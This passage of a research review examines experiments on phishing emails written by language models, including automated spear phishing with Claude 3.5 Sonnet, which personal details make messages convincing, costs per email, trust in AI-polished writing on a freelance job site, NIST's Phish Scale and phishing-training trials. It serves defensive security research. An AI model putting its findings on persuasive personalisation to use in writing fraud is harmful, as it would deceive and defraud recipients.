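| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
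| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles and made almost no difference for people with long ones. Czybik and colleagues think the models stuck to the facts when they had only a few, but paraphrased and went off topic when they had many.

Their measurements only partly support this. Long profiles differed more from the wording of the source text than short ones did, but the share of the profile's words that reached the email was nearly the same (a median of 17% for long profiles and 18% for short ones). Another possibility is that people with a lot about them online are often senior academics, who receive many real conference invitations and ignore most of them.

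The 24.2% rate for human-written personalised emails comes from only 99 deliveries, so the true rate could be between 17% and 34%. The observed rate is still well above the 10.4% for machine-written emails. Since the writer had the same information as the models, the advantage must come mainly from how the writer chose and used the facts. The result also depends on one specialist's skill, and another might have done better or worse. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models, so a fraudster using a stronger model could probably close some of the gap.

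### Warnings, filters and clicks

A week before the first phishing emails went out, every employee received a message announcing the training and linking to advice on spotting phishing. The warning probably lowered all the click rates. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people without a warning clicked more often.

The researchers also had the university's spam filter let their emails through, which a real attacker could not arrange. This may have mattered less than it seems, because the commercial filter flagged only 1 of the 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. But they add that a filter could have caught the campaign by its sender names once somebody had recognised the pattern. A fraudster who reuses names or domains would therefore have some emails blocked that were delivered in the experiment.

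People's impressions of the emails are harder to assess, because only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed a survey afterwards. Those of the 19 who had received a machine-personalised email reported feeling little pressure to click. If that is typical, looking for an urgent tone, which CISA still lists as a warning sign, would not have helped much against these emails.

Clicking a link also does not mean losing money or a password. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* went further and counted who entered data on the linked page. Of 684 people who received machine-written emails, 87 clicked and 35 entered data, or 40% of those who clicked. If the same share held in Braunschweig, about 4 in 100 people who received a machine-personalised email would have entered data. This is a rough estimate, since people may be more willing to enter data on some kinds of page than others.

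### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

The press has widely reported a much higher click rate. In a summary of its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft gives a 54% click-through rate for AI-automated phishing emails, a 4.5-fold increase. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* reports the comparison as 54% against 12% for "standard attempts", and its full headline contrasts AI phishing with human phishing.

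The figures almost certainly come from a university experiment with 101 volunteers, rather than from Microsoft's own data on the five billion emails it screens a day. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports exactly these two percentages. Microsoft's full report (2025) cites the 2024 preprint of that paper as the source for a claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

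Heiding and colleagues, who also tested language models as phishing detectors, recruited people through flyers and emails around universities and offered a $5 gift card. Volunteers gave their university and field of work, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

| Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
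| Control, adapted from real spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| The same system with human checks | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The 12% is for spam that the researchers had received and toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The human experts' emails got the same 54% as the machine's. Carefully prepared emails therefore did much better than ordinary spam, whoever wrote them, but the data don't support the headline that people fall for AI phishing 4.5 times more often than for human phishing.

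The human experts also wrote a single message for all recipients. It appeared to come from a researcher at a top university and described a research project spanning several fields, with a deadline and few places. This message worked as well as emails that a model had tailored to each recipient's work, which makes it more likely that some of the gain in Braunschweig came from choosing a subject that academics care about.

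With such small groups, the 54% click rate for automated emails could plausibly be anything from 35% to 71%. The result for human-written emails is even less certain, because a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 emails. Recipients clicked the link in 8 of those 11 (72%), compared with 5 of the 13 emails with the intended formatting (38%).

The rates are also much higher than in Braunschweig, partly because the volunteers had signed up for emails from strangers and told the researchers what they worked on, whereas the Braunschweig staff had just been warned about phishing. Those differences have little to do with how dangerous AI phishing is. But the automated system also used stronger models and researched people more thoroughly, and the researchers judged 88% of its profiles accurate and sufficient. Each email cost about 4 cents, close to the 3 cents in Braunschweig.

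The 50-fold claim is based on estimated profits. Heiding and colleagues had no data on how often a click earns a fraudster money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online business, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. They also assumed $136 per victim and $16,120 to build the software. On these assumptions, a fraudster in a country with average global wages would have to target between 2,832 and 45,860 people to break even. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on the conversion rate, which nobody knows for phishing.

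### Which details make a message believable

Volunteers in Heiding and colleagues' experiment explained why they had or hadn't trusted their email. About 40% of those who answered in the two AI groups mentioned personal relevance as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the human-expert group and nobody in the control group. Volunteers trusted the writing and layout of the AI emails about as much as those of the human experts' emails. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, whose address used a domain the researchers had set up.

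Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of personal detail in phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o used these details to write eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

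| Details available to the model | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The increases are modest, and for opening the link only the highest level was clearly different from the lowest. The percentages are a poor guide to real click rates, since these people knew they were looking at phishing and no link worked, but they are more useful for comparing levels. Among those who wouldn't open the link, more detail also reduced the share who would report the email, from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, and raised the share who would just delete it, from 14% to 20%. This matters to an organisation because its security staff learn nothing from an email that someone deletes.

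Emails from a named person who mentioned the participant's coworker had the highest average rating, 65.7, compared with 55.2 for emails from a department or organisation. But all 300 of these emails were at the highest level of detail, so the study can't separate the effect of mentioning a coworker from that of the other details.

Participants also explained in their own words what made their most and least convincing emails believable or suspicious. Of the 329 mentions of personal relevance, 220 counted in the email's favour, and most of the other 109 were about details that were wrong or too vague. For example, one person received a message about their lesson plans but doesn't write any. This may help explain the Braunschweig result for long profiles. Francia and colleagues' model had accurate details from the participants themselves, while the Braunschweig models had to work out from web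 pages which facts belonged to the person and which of them mattered.

Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, found that emails based on people's social-media posts aroused less suspicion than real phishing emails. Real phishing emails are a fairly weak baseline, much like the adapted spam Heiding and colleagues used, because many aren't aimed at a particular person.

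Some participants in Francia and colleagues' study judged emails by their tone and stock phrases rather than by mistakes. They distrusted emails that sounded too flattering, too friendly or "mechanical". One thought that phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" probably meant a scam, though many honest people open their emails that way. Others found an email convincing because its casual tone matched the way their own office writes. Comments on style were almost evenly divided, with 152 in the emails' favour and 174 against, as were comments on urgency, with 43 in favour and 39 against.

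Participants more consistently treated the email's request and the channel it came through as warnings. They counted the requested action against the email in 123 of the 161 times they mentioned it, often because it involved a password or a sensitive document. They counted the channel against it in 58 of 62 mentions. Several said that a real request of that kind would have come by phone or text, and one would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking a link.

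## Trust in polished writing: message experiments and a freelance job market

Some participants in *Engineered Persuasion* distrusted emails that sounded "mechanical", but they already knew they were looking at phishing, and most people reading their mail have had no such warning. If most people came to distrust polished writing, fraudsters would gain less from language models, but honest people who use the same tools would also lose out. In experiments, readers have mostly kept trusting polished messages. Employers on a freelance job site became more sceptical, and the site's records show how much less weight they gave to written applications and what they relied on instead.

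### What readers think of a sender who may have used AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the group, it was a thank-you note from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job or feedback on a marketing project. GPT-4o wrote all four emails and the researchers lightly edited them. Participants then learned different things about where the email came from, and rated Alex on ten traits such as sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence. A combined score of zero is about the average for everyone who read the same email.

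| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex may have written it or may have generated it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot generated all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use was very large, at 1.69 standard deviations (researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect). But people who were told nothing about AI rated Alex about as highly as people who knew Alex had written every word. The difference of 0.04 could easily be chance.

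Participants who heard that Alex might have used AI marked Alex down by about a fifth of the full penalty. Zhu and Molnar infer that these participants thought there was a 19% chance that AI had written the email. They assume that participants averaged the two impressions, weighting each by how likely it seemed. Zhu and Molnar also suggest that people may have given Alex the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing a friend is worse than being taken in.

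Zhu and Molnar find this trust striking because 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But the 46% counts people, not messages, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The average participant had done this on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), sometimes only to edit. A 19% guess that a chatbot had generated a whole email is therefore not obviously naive.

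The group that heard nothing seems not to have considered that AI might have been used, even though the experiment took place in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. If its members had allowed for even a 16% chance of AI use, and disliked it as much as the others did, their average would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.43.

### Who pays for disclosure

Other researchers have also found that people think less of a message once they know that AI helped write it. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2025) in which people read a fictitious company's apology for a data breach. Those who read that ChatGPT had helped generate it found the same apology less sincere and less empathetic, and were less willing to forgive the company. Glikson and Asscher (2023) found a similar effect for apologies between people, but it was weaker when the writer had used AI only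 to translate or correct grammar.

This penalty does little against fraud, because fraudsters won't admit to using AI. It falls on honest senders who do, and gives them a reason to stop admitting it. Labels or watermarks that software adds automatically would not depend on the sender's honesty, but they would still mark many honest messages.

Polished writing makes a better impression on readers when nobody mentions AI. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write a paragraph on each of three political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's rating of the issue, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own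 paragraph 63% of the time.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative and their writers 8 points more confident. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high with AI assistance, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 80%.

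AI raised perceived confidence by 18 points for writers whose unaided writing ranked at the 10th percentile for confidence, and by 3 points for those at the 90th. The paragraphs therefore became more alike in the qualities readers use to tell writers apart.

To find out whether better impressions affect behaviour, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 other readers 20 pence of real money per round. Readers could keep it or send some to the author of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the author would receive triple the amount sent and could choose how much to return. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. The difference was 0.58 pence where AI had changed readers' impressions a little and 2.49 pence where it had changed them a lot.

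This trial ran in June 2026, so readers were still rewarding polished writing more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a suspicious request, because a few pence were at stake and the writers had only given political opinions.

### Can people recognise machine-written text?

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study at Brigham Young University and shares some authors with *Engineered Persuasion*. Volunteers gave their job, workplace, hobbies and something from home that they had recently posted about online. GPT-4 used these details to write spear phishing text messages. Students on courses that covered phishing or deception followed the same instructions and had 15 minutes to write up to four messages. The researchers removed the students' incomplete and obviously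 poor messages.

About a month later, 25 of 41 volunteers came back. Each ranked 12 printed messages from most to least convincing and marked the point in the ranking above which the messages would have fooled them. GPT-4 had written half of the messages and students the other half, and the volunteers also guessed which ones a machine had written.

People were right in 52% of 300 judgments, according to a summary by the email-security company Paubox of the version published in a journal in 2026. Guessing would give 50%. With so few judgments, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 58%, so people may have had a slight ability, but not enough to be useful.

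Their theories contradicted one another. Some thought AI writes too formally, others too generically. Some took perfect grammar as a sign of AI and typos as proof of a human writer. Twelve of the 25 admitted at some point that they were relying mainly on instinct.

Emojis appeared in 66% of GPT-4's messages and 2% of the students', so a participant who labelled only the messages with emojis as machine-written would have been right about 82% of the time. Only five people mentioned emojis, and three of them took emojis as a sign of a human writer. The rule would also have stopped working as soon as an attacker told the model to leave emojis out.

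A program trained on the messages did better than people, with 88.7% accuracy even after the researchers removed the emojis. This suggests that machine text has patterns people don't notice. But all the machine messages came from one model and one style of instruction, so the program might do much worse on messages from other models or instructions.

The pilot is weaker evidence on whether GPT-4 wrote more convincing messages than the students. Francia, Taylor and colleagues conclude that people often found GPT-4's more convincing. Paubox reports that 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students' would have fooled their targets, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 percentage points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's. The topic made a clearer difference. Messages about the target's job would have fooled them 38% of the time, compared with 19% for hobbies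 and 17% for social media posts.

### Recognising a machine is not the same as recognising a fraud

All 300 messages in the pilot were phishing, so a participant who correctly labelled one as human-written was still looking at a fraud. In ordinary mail, many honest people use AI too. If language models wrote 60% of the frauds and 40% of the genuine messages in the earlier example of 1,000 messages with 200 frauds, a reader who recognised machine text perfectly would find that 27% of it was fraudulent, compared with 20% of all messages. For a reader who was right only 52% of the time, 20.3% of the messages they labelled as machine-written would be frauds, so the labels would barely help identify fraud.

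Grammar is a poor guide to whether a message is genuine. The old advice is to treat a mistake as a sign of fraud, but someone who thinks like the volunteers in Utah may take the same mistake as a sign that a real person wrote the message. A fraudster can also ask a language model to add a few mistakes.

Both rules can harm honest people who write in a second language. If they write unaided, their mistakes make them look like fraudsters to readers who follow the old advice. If they have a chatbot correct the text, readers who associate perfect grammar with machines may doubt that they wrote it. A native speaker can more easily write prose that is correct and still sounds personal.

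None of these experiments measured how often this happens to second-language writers. Röttger and colleagues' results imply that AI help would mostly benefit these writers as long as readers don't suspect it, because it makes writers seem more like native speakers. The benefit could turn into a penalty once readers start to wonder about AI. Glikson and Asscher found that people are more forgiving of translation and grammar help, but readers have to know that the writer used AI for nothing else. They can't tell that from the text, and a fraudster could also claim to have used AI only for translation or grammar.

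### What a tailored job application used to reveal

Participants in these experiments read a few messages, mostly with nothing at stake, while employers who hire online read many and lose money if they choose badly. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short one-off jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a brief written proposal. More of the workers live in India than in any other country.

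Galdin and Silbert built on a theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but writing a good proposal costs an able worker less effort than it costs a weak one, so the proposal is a costly signal. In their model, a proposal that takes effort *e* costs a worker of ability *a*

½ × exp(−*a*) × *e*²

The term exp(−*a*) gets smaller as ability rises. Suppose it is 1 for a weak worker and 0.5 for an able one, and that each extra unit of effort raises a worker's expected earnings by $2. The weak worker stops at an effort of 2, because more effort would cost more than $2 per unit, and the able worker stops at 4 for the same reason. Able workers therefore send better proposals, and employers can sensibly prefer them even though they have no use for the writing itself. If a language model gives everyone a proposal as good as the able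 worker's for free, employers can no longer use proposals to tell able workers from weak ones.

Their data covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on how well the worker had tailored the proposal to the job, for example by showing that they understood the task. The rest depended on whether the proposal mentioned relevant skills and experience, and whether it used mostly correct English and a professional tone. A proposal that was nearly identical to another from the same worker got no points for tailoring.

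The dollar values in the table are the price cuts that would have improved a worker's chance of being hired by the same amount. They cover only applications that employers probably looked at.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Value of a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
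| Change in the chance of a five-star result per extra point of proposal score | +1.7 points | none |

In Galdin and Silbert's figures, a better proposal kept 58% of its value after language models arrived, though they summarise the change as employers paying for tailored proposals before but not after. The value of each point of the score fell more steeply, from about $9 to $3, because scores became more spread out.

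Employers had good reason to give proposals less weight. Before ChatGPT, the proposals of hired workers helped predict whether they would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards they didn't, and the later sample, though smaller, is large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The time workers spent on their applications still predicted good results almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score slightly lower.

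Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal. Even this small effort was enough to make proposals informative.

Before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the tailoring criteria alone was worth about $27, against $6.60 for a group of criteria that covered English, tone, skills and experience. Galdin and Silbert treat the second figure as indistinguishable from zero, but it is about seven times its margin of statistical error, so it was probably small but real. They attribute the gap to workers being able to perfect one proposal and paste it into every application. This suggests that second-language writers lost little from imperfect English if their proposals showed they had read the job post. But because the $6.60 covers the whole group, we can't tell what employers would have paid for English alone.

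### How employers reacted to an AI writing tool

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the tool that Freelancer.com launched in April 2023. It wrote a tailored letter with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. They examined 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, and measured tailoring by how much a letter used the job post's distinctive words.

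Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. After the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a callback (a private chat with the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting a job offer disappeared. The change began within the first month and lasted through the period Cui and colleagues studied.

The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the tool, by 36% compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of that 36% may come from letters written with ChatGPT, which the site couldn't detect. But it probably also reflects a loss for people who tailored their letters by hand, because employers couldn't tell their letters from AI-written ones.

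Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, which they couldn't write themselves because the site calculates them from past jobs and reviews. The link between these scores and callbacks became 22% stronger. Galdin and Silbert similarly found that the value of a better reputation rose from about $28 to $46. The two studies don't confirm this shift in separate markets, though, since both use data from the same site and the jobs overlap.

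Employers' use of tailoring when choosing whom to call back fell by 51% among those who had hired on the site in the three months before the launch, and by 28.5% among those who hadn't. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed the change more easily because they knew what applications used to look like.

### Who gained and who lost

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on workers by simulating the market as it was before ChatGPT, but with proposals that revealed nothing about a worker's ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, and without a way to show that they were worth it, they lost jobs to cheaper competitors. Workers' profiles were a poor substitute for informative proposals, because what employers could see on them accounted for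 only about 3% of the differences in ability.

Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, mainly because of lower wages. Employers' gains rose by less than 1%, because the savings on wages slightly outweighed the weaker work they got. Hiring rose by 2% for workers with the highest reputations and fell by about 7% for newcomers and for those with low reputations. It rose by 4.5% for workers living in English-speaking countries and fell by 2.5% for those in South Asia. The loss of polished writing as a signal could therefore offset some of the help that second-language writers get from AI.

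These are simulated results, and the real market has changed less. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, in the months after the tool's launch. Galdin and Silbert assumed that proposals lost all their value, but in their data proposals kept more than half of it. The average winning price fell by about 5% between their two periods, from $113 to $108, which matches the simulated fall in wages, but this could have other causes, such as AI making coding work quicker.

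Workers who put effort into a machine-written letter may still have gained something. More than 75% of the letters written with the tool went out within a minute of the click. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on one, the chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is large compared with the average chance of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that workers may simply have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

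### How far a hiring market can stand in for fraud

Employers reading proposals and people reading email both have to judge strangers from text that anyone can now produce easily. Personal detail in an email, like tailoring in a proposal, suggests that the sender took some trouble, but the automated system in Braunschweig could personalise an email for about 3 cents. A reader who trusts a message because it mentions their work is treating tailoring as a sign of effort, an inference that stopped working for employers on Freelancer.com.

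Employers probably noticed the change more easily. After ChatGPT's launch, they received an average of 63 applications per job, up from 29, and could compare them side by side. Zhu and Molnar's participants read a single email, and most people who get a message from their bank have nothing to compare it with. Employers also find out how the job went, whereas a person who deletes a genuine message because they think it is fake may never learn of the mistake.

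Trusting the wrong message also costs more in fraud than in hiring. An employer who picks a weaker applicant usually still gets some work and often pays less for it, which is why employers lost nothing overall in the simulation. A fraud victim gets nothing in return, so small losses in the hiring market don't imply small losses from fraud. The motives differ too, since most freelancers who use AI to write a proposal intend to do the job.

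The biggest difference is that employers could also rely on each worker's record, which Freelancer.com keeps itself and a well-written proposal can't alter. An ordinary inbox shows no such score next to the sender's name. Cui and colleagues expect AI to do more harm in markets without these records, such as those for first-time job seekers. Relying on records also puts honest people with no history at a disadvantage, like the newcomers in the simulation. A reader who trusted only familiar senders would avoid many frauds, but would also turn away a genuine organisation writing for the first time.

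## Teaching new warning signs: a test at Walmart and two training trials

When staff can no longer rely on bad grammar to spot fraud, organisations usually start by teaching them other signs, such as those on CISA's current list. This helps only if the new signs separate fraud from honest mail better than spelling now does, and if people notice them while working.

NIST, the source of the checklist that Neil and colleagues applied to the phish bowls, sorts cues into five types. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, list 23 cues under these headings:

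- errors, such as bad spelling or details that contradict each other
- technical indicators, such as a lookalike domain or a link whose text hides its real address
- visual presentation, such as a missing or outdated logo
- language and content, such as urgency, threats, a generic greeting or a request for sensitive information
- common tactics, such as posing as a colleague or offering something too good to be true

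### Twenty-six cues at Walmart

In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) worked with Walmart's security researchers to test 26 cues of five types in a simulated phishing campaign on more than 50,000 of the company's employees. Of these employees, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Nearly 3,000 then answered a survey, and the preliminary results suggest that clicking did not differ between the types of cue.

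A type that protected people much better than the others would have been the obvious one to teach. The lack of a difference doesn't mean that cues are useless, because all five types could deter people equally. The survey is also too small to rule out modest differences. If the respondents divided evenly among the five types and clicked as often as everyone else, the click rates for two types could differ by nearly 3 percentage points by chance.

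At most 6% of the employees in the campaign responded, and people who agree to answer questions about a phishing test may not be typical, though NIST's draft invitation for a survey of this kind addresses everyone who received the email, whether they clicked, reported it or did neither. Click records from the whole campaign would be a better test, with about 1,900 people per cue if the researchers divided the employees evenly.

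### How NIST rates an email's difficulty

A 5% click rate in a phishing test is more concerning if the fake email was crude than if it was convincing. NIST designed the Phish Scale to help the people who run these tests account for that difference. It combines the number of cues in an email with how well the email's story fits the recipients' work.

The rater first counts every instance of every cue, so five spelling mistakes count as five. Up to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many". The rater then gives the story an even score from 0 to 8 on each of five points:

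1. It imitates a process at the recipients' workplace.
2. It is relevant to their jobs.
3. It fits current events, such as the end of the financial year.
4. It makes them worry about what happens if they don't click.
5. They have had training or warnings about this kind of email.

The first four scores count towards the total and the rater subtracts the fifth, which gives a result between −8 and 32. A total of 10 or less is a weak fit, 11 to 17 is medium and 18 or more is strong. The two results together give the difficulty of detecting the email:

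| Cues | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderate | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some | Moderate to least difficult | Moderate | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderate | Moderate |

Suppose an email asks staff to confirm their bank details before payday. It has 11 cues, five of them spelling mistakes. Its story scores 6, 6, 4 and 4, minus 6 for earlier training, for a total of 14. Together, these make the email moderately difficult to detect. If a language model corrects the spelling, six cues remain and the email becomes very difficult to detect, although the request is the same.

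The emails in the phish bowls averaged 12.8 cues each. Without the spelling and grammar irregularities they would have averaged 9.3, just above the limit for "few". A model that also adds the recipient's name and a full signature removes two more cues. If most phishing emails end up with few cues, the scale can tell them apart only by how well the story fits.

The scale also counts some features in both directions. Imitating a business process is one of the 23 cues, so it makes the email's rating easier on the first measure, but it also improves the fit, which makes the rating harder on the second. Urgency has the same problem, because a deadline can make people worry about not clicking. Dawkins and Jacobs define cues as features that either alert people or push them to click, and the scale counts both kinds the same way.

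### San Diego: eight months of simulated phishing

UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent its staff about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 employees, whom the medical centre had randomly assigned to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page with either tips or an interactive exercise, in a standard version or one adapted to the email they had just clicked on. The adapted tips page showed that email with its warning signs highlighted in red.

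The employees received a mix of ten different emails, so a difficult month could not pass for a failure of training. These are the click rates, as a share of emails delivered, for six of the ten:

| Subject of the email | No training | Average of the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
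| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all ten emails, the average click rate was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the training groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points when calculated before rounding. A gap this consistent in so large a trial is very unlikely to be due to chance, but overall click rates varied far more between emails, from 1.8% for the password reset to 30.8% for the vacation policy.

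The four kinds of training did about equally well, with averages between 11.9% and 12.2%. Employees who saw the warning signs highlighted on the email that had just fooled them averaged 12.0%, against 12.2% for those who saw general tips. This comparison was the trial's closest test of whether pointing out signs helps, and the gain was negligible.

The 1.7 points probably understate the training pages' effect on the people who saw them, since employees saw a page only if they clicked. After the first month 9.7% of all employees had clicked on at least one email, and after the eighth 56% had. If that share grew steadily, only about a quarter of a training group had seen a page by the time an average email arrived. That quarter would have had to click 6 or 7 points less often to produce the whole difference. This is a rough estimate, and the medical centre's overall risk still fell by only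 1.7 points, because the method trains people only after they have clicked.

Few people read the training. Depending on the format, 37% to 51% of visits to the pages ended immediately, and people completed the training in only 24%. Fatigue doesn't seem to be the reason, since people completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had left one unfinished. But people choose whether to finish, and those who do may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself helped, because people who finished the tips page showed no such advantage. Each additional tips page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Only people who click repeatedly get to complete several pages, so the increase may reflect their existing habits more than any effect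 of the pages.

Employees also had to take a yearly security course made by KnowBe4. Those who had taken it in the last month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. Since the control group took the course too, the trial measures only what the pages added to it.

Ho and colleagues describe two earlier trials by Lain and colleagues with similarly discouraging results. In a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees of one company, people who received training pages clicked more often than those who received none. In a smaller trial, training helped a little, but no more than emails that warned employees of consequences for failing again. So the benefit may come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

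### A trial at a financial technology firm

San Diego trained people after they clicked. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training that came first, at an American financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned 6,023 employees to video lectures with a quiz and 6,026 to the same lectures followed by exercises in spotting suspicious features in sample emails. Another 462 had no training until the trial was over. Each of the 12,511 then received one simulated phishing email within three months. The rates are shares of emails delivered:

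| Group | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the untrained group was small because regulations required the firm to train most of its staff. That group's true click rate could plausibly be up to 2.7 points higher or lower than 9.8%. Training could have lowered the click rate by as much as 2 points or raised it by more than 3. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit, but not one the size of San Diego's.

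*Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster from Purdue University, shows how unstable results can be when the control group is small. It seems to cover an early part of the same trial, with about 4,000 employees, in which interactive training raised reporting by 37% compared with no training. In the full sample the increase was about 11%, which could easily be due to chance.

Three of the firm's security staff had rated the difficulty of the emails with the Phish Scale. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The scale therefore ranked the emails correctly, but difficulty explained less than 1% of the variation in whether a given person clicked.

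Training may have helped with the hard emails. It lowered clicks on them by 9 to 10 percentage points more than on easy ones, and chance would produce a pattern this uneven only about 1.4% of the time. Rozema and Davis still count this hypothesis as unsupported. Only about 170 untrained people could have received a hard email, so the result depends on how about 15 people behaved. It deserves a test with a larger untrained group, because hard emails have few errors and a plausible story, like the ones language models write.

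### People who click more than once

Records from 17 simulated campaigns that a large American university sent to faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020 point to a further problem with teaching cues. Employees who clicked in one campaign saw a training page, and they clicked in the next campaign 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. After allowing for some people being more likely to click in general, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, estimate that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw the page, so the page may not have caused the increase.

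The increase was larger when the next email used similar cues, the opposite of what one would expect if people had learned to recognise those cues. Pages that marked the warning signs on the email made the increase slightly larger. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that appealed to emotion and explained the mental shortcuts that phishing exploits, largely removed it. There were only 17 campaigns, and the pages also differed in other ways, so the evidence for any one feature is fairly weak. Highlighting the signs gave no visible benefit in San Diego either.

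### The case for training

Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 replied to the San Diego results in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* He called such studies limited and said they never run the training as his company recommends, with a simulated email at least once a month. He said training and simulations cut the share of people who click from more than 30% among new customers to under 5%. He argued that technical defences will always let some fraud through, so people need to know how to recognise and report it. He acknowledged that working for a training company biases him.

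San Diego's emails were close to monthly, so frequency is unlikely to explain the difference. The fall from 30% to 5% was measured without an untrained comparison group, and the choice of emails could account for most of it. An organisation that started with San Diego's vacation email and ended with its login email would have seen clicks fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Customers may also learn to recognise the style of the tests. The median click rate in email simulations was 1.4% in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. San Diego's trained employees averaged about nine times that rate, probably more because the emails were different than because the people were.

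Proofpoint, whose platform delivered San Diego's training pages, called the results predictable from what researchers know about how people learn. It thus defended training in principle but conceded that its common form does little. In Dawkins and Haney's *Beyond the Click* (2026), three experts discuss why many programmes fail to change behaviour and why they need more meaningful measures of success.

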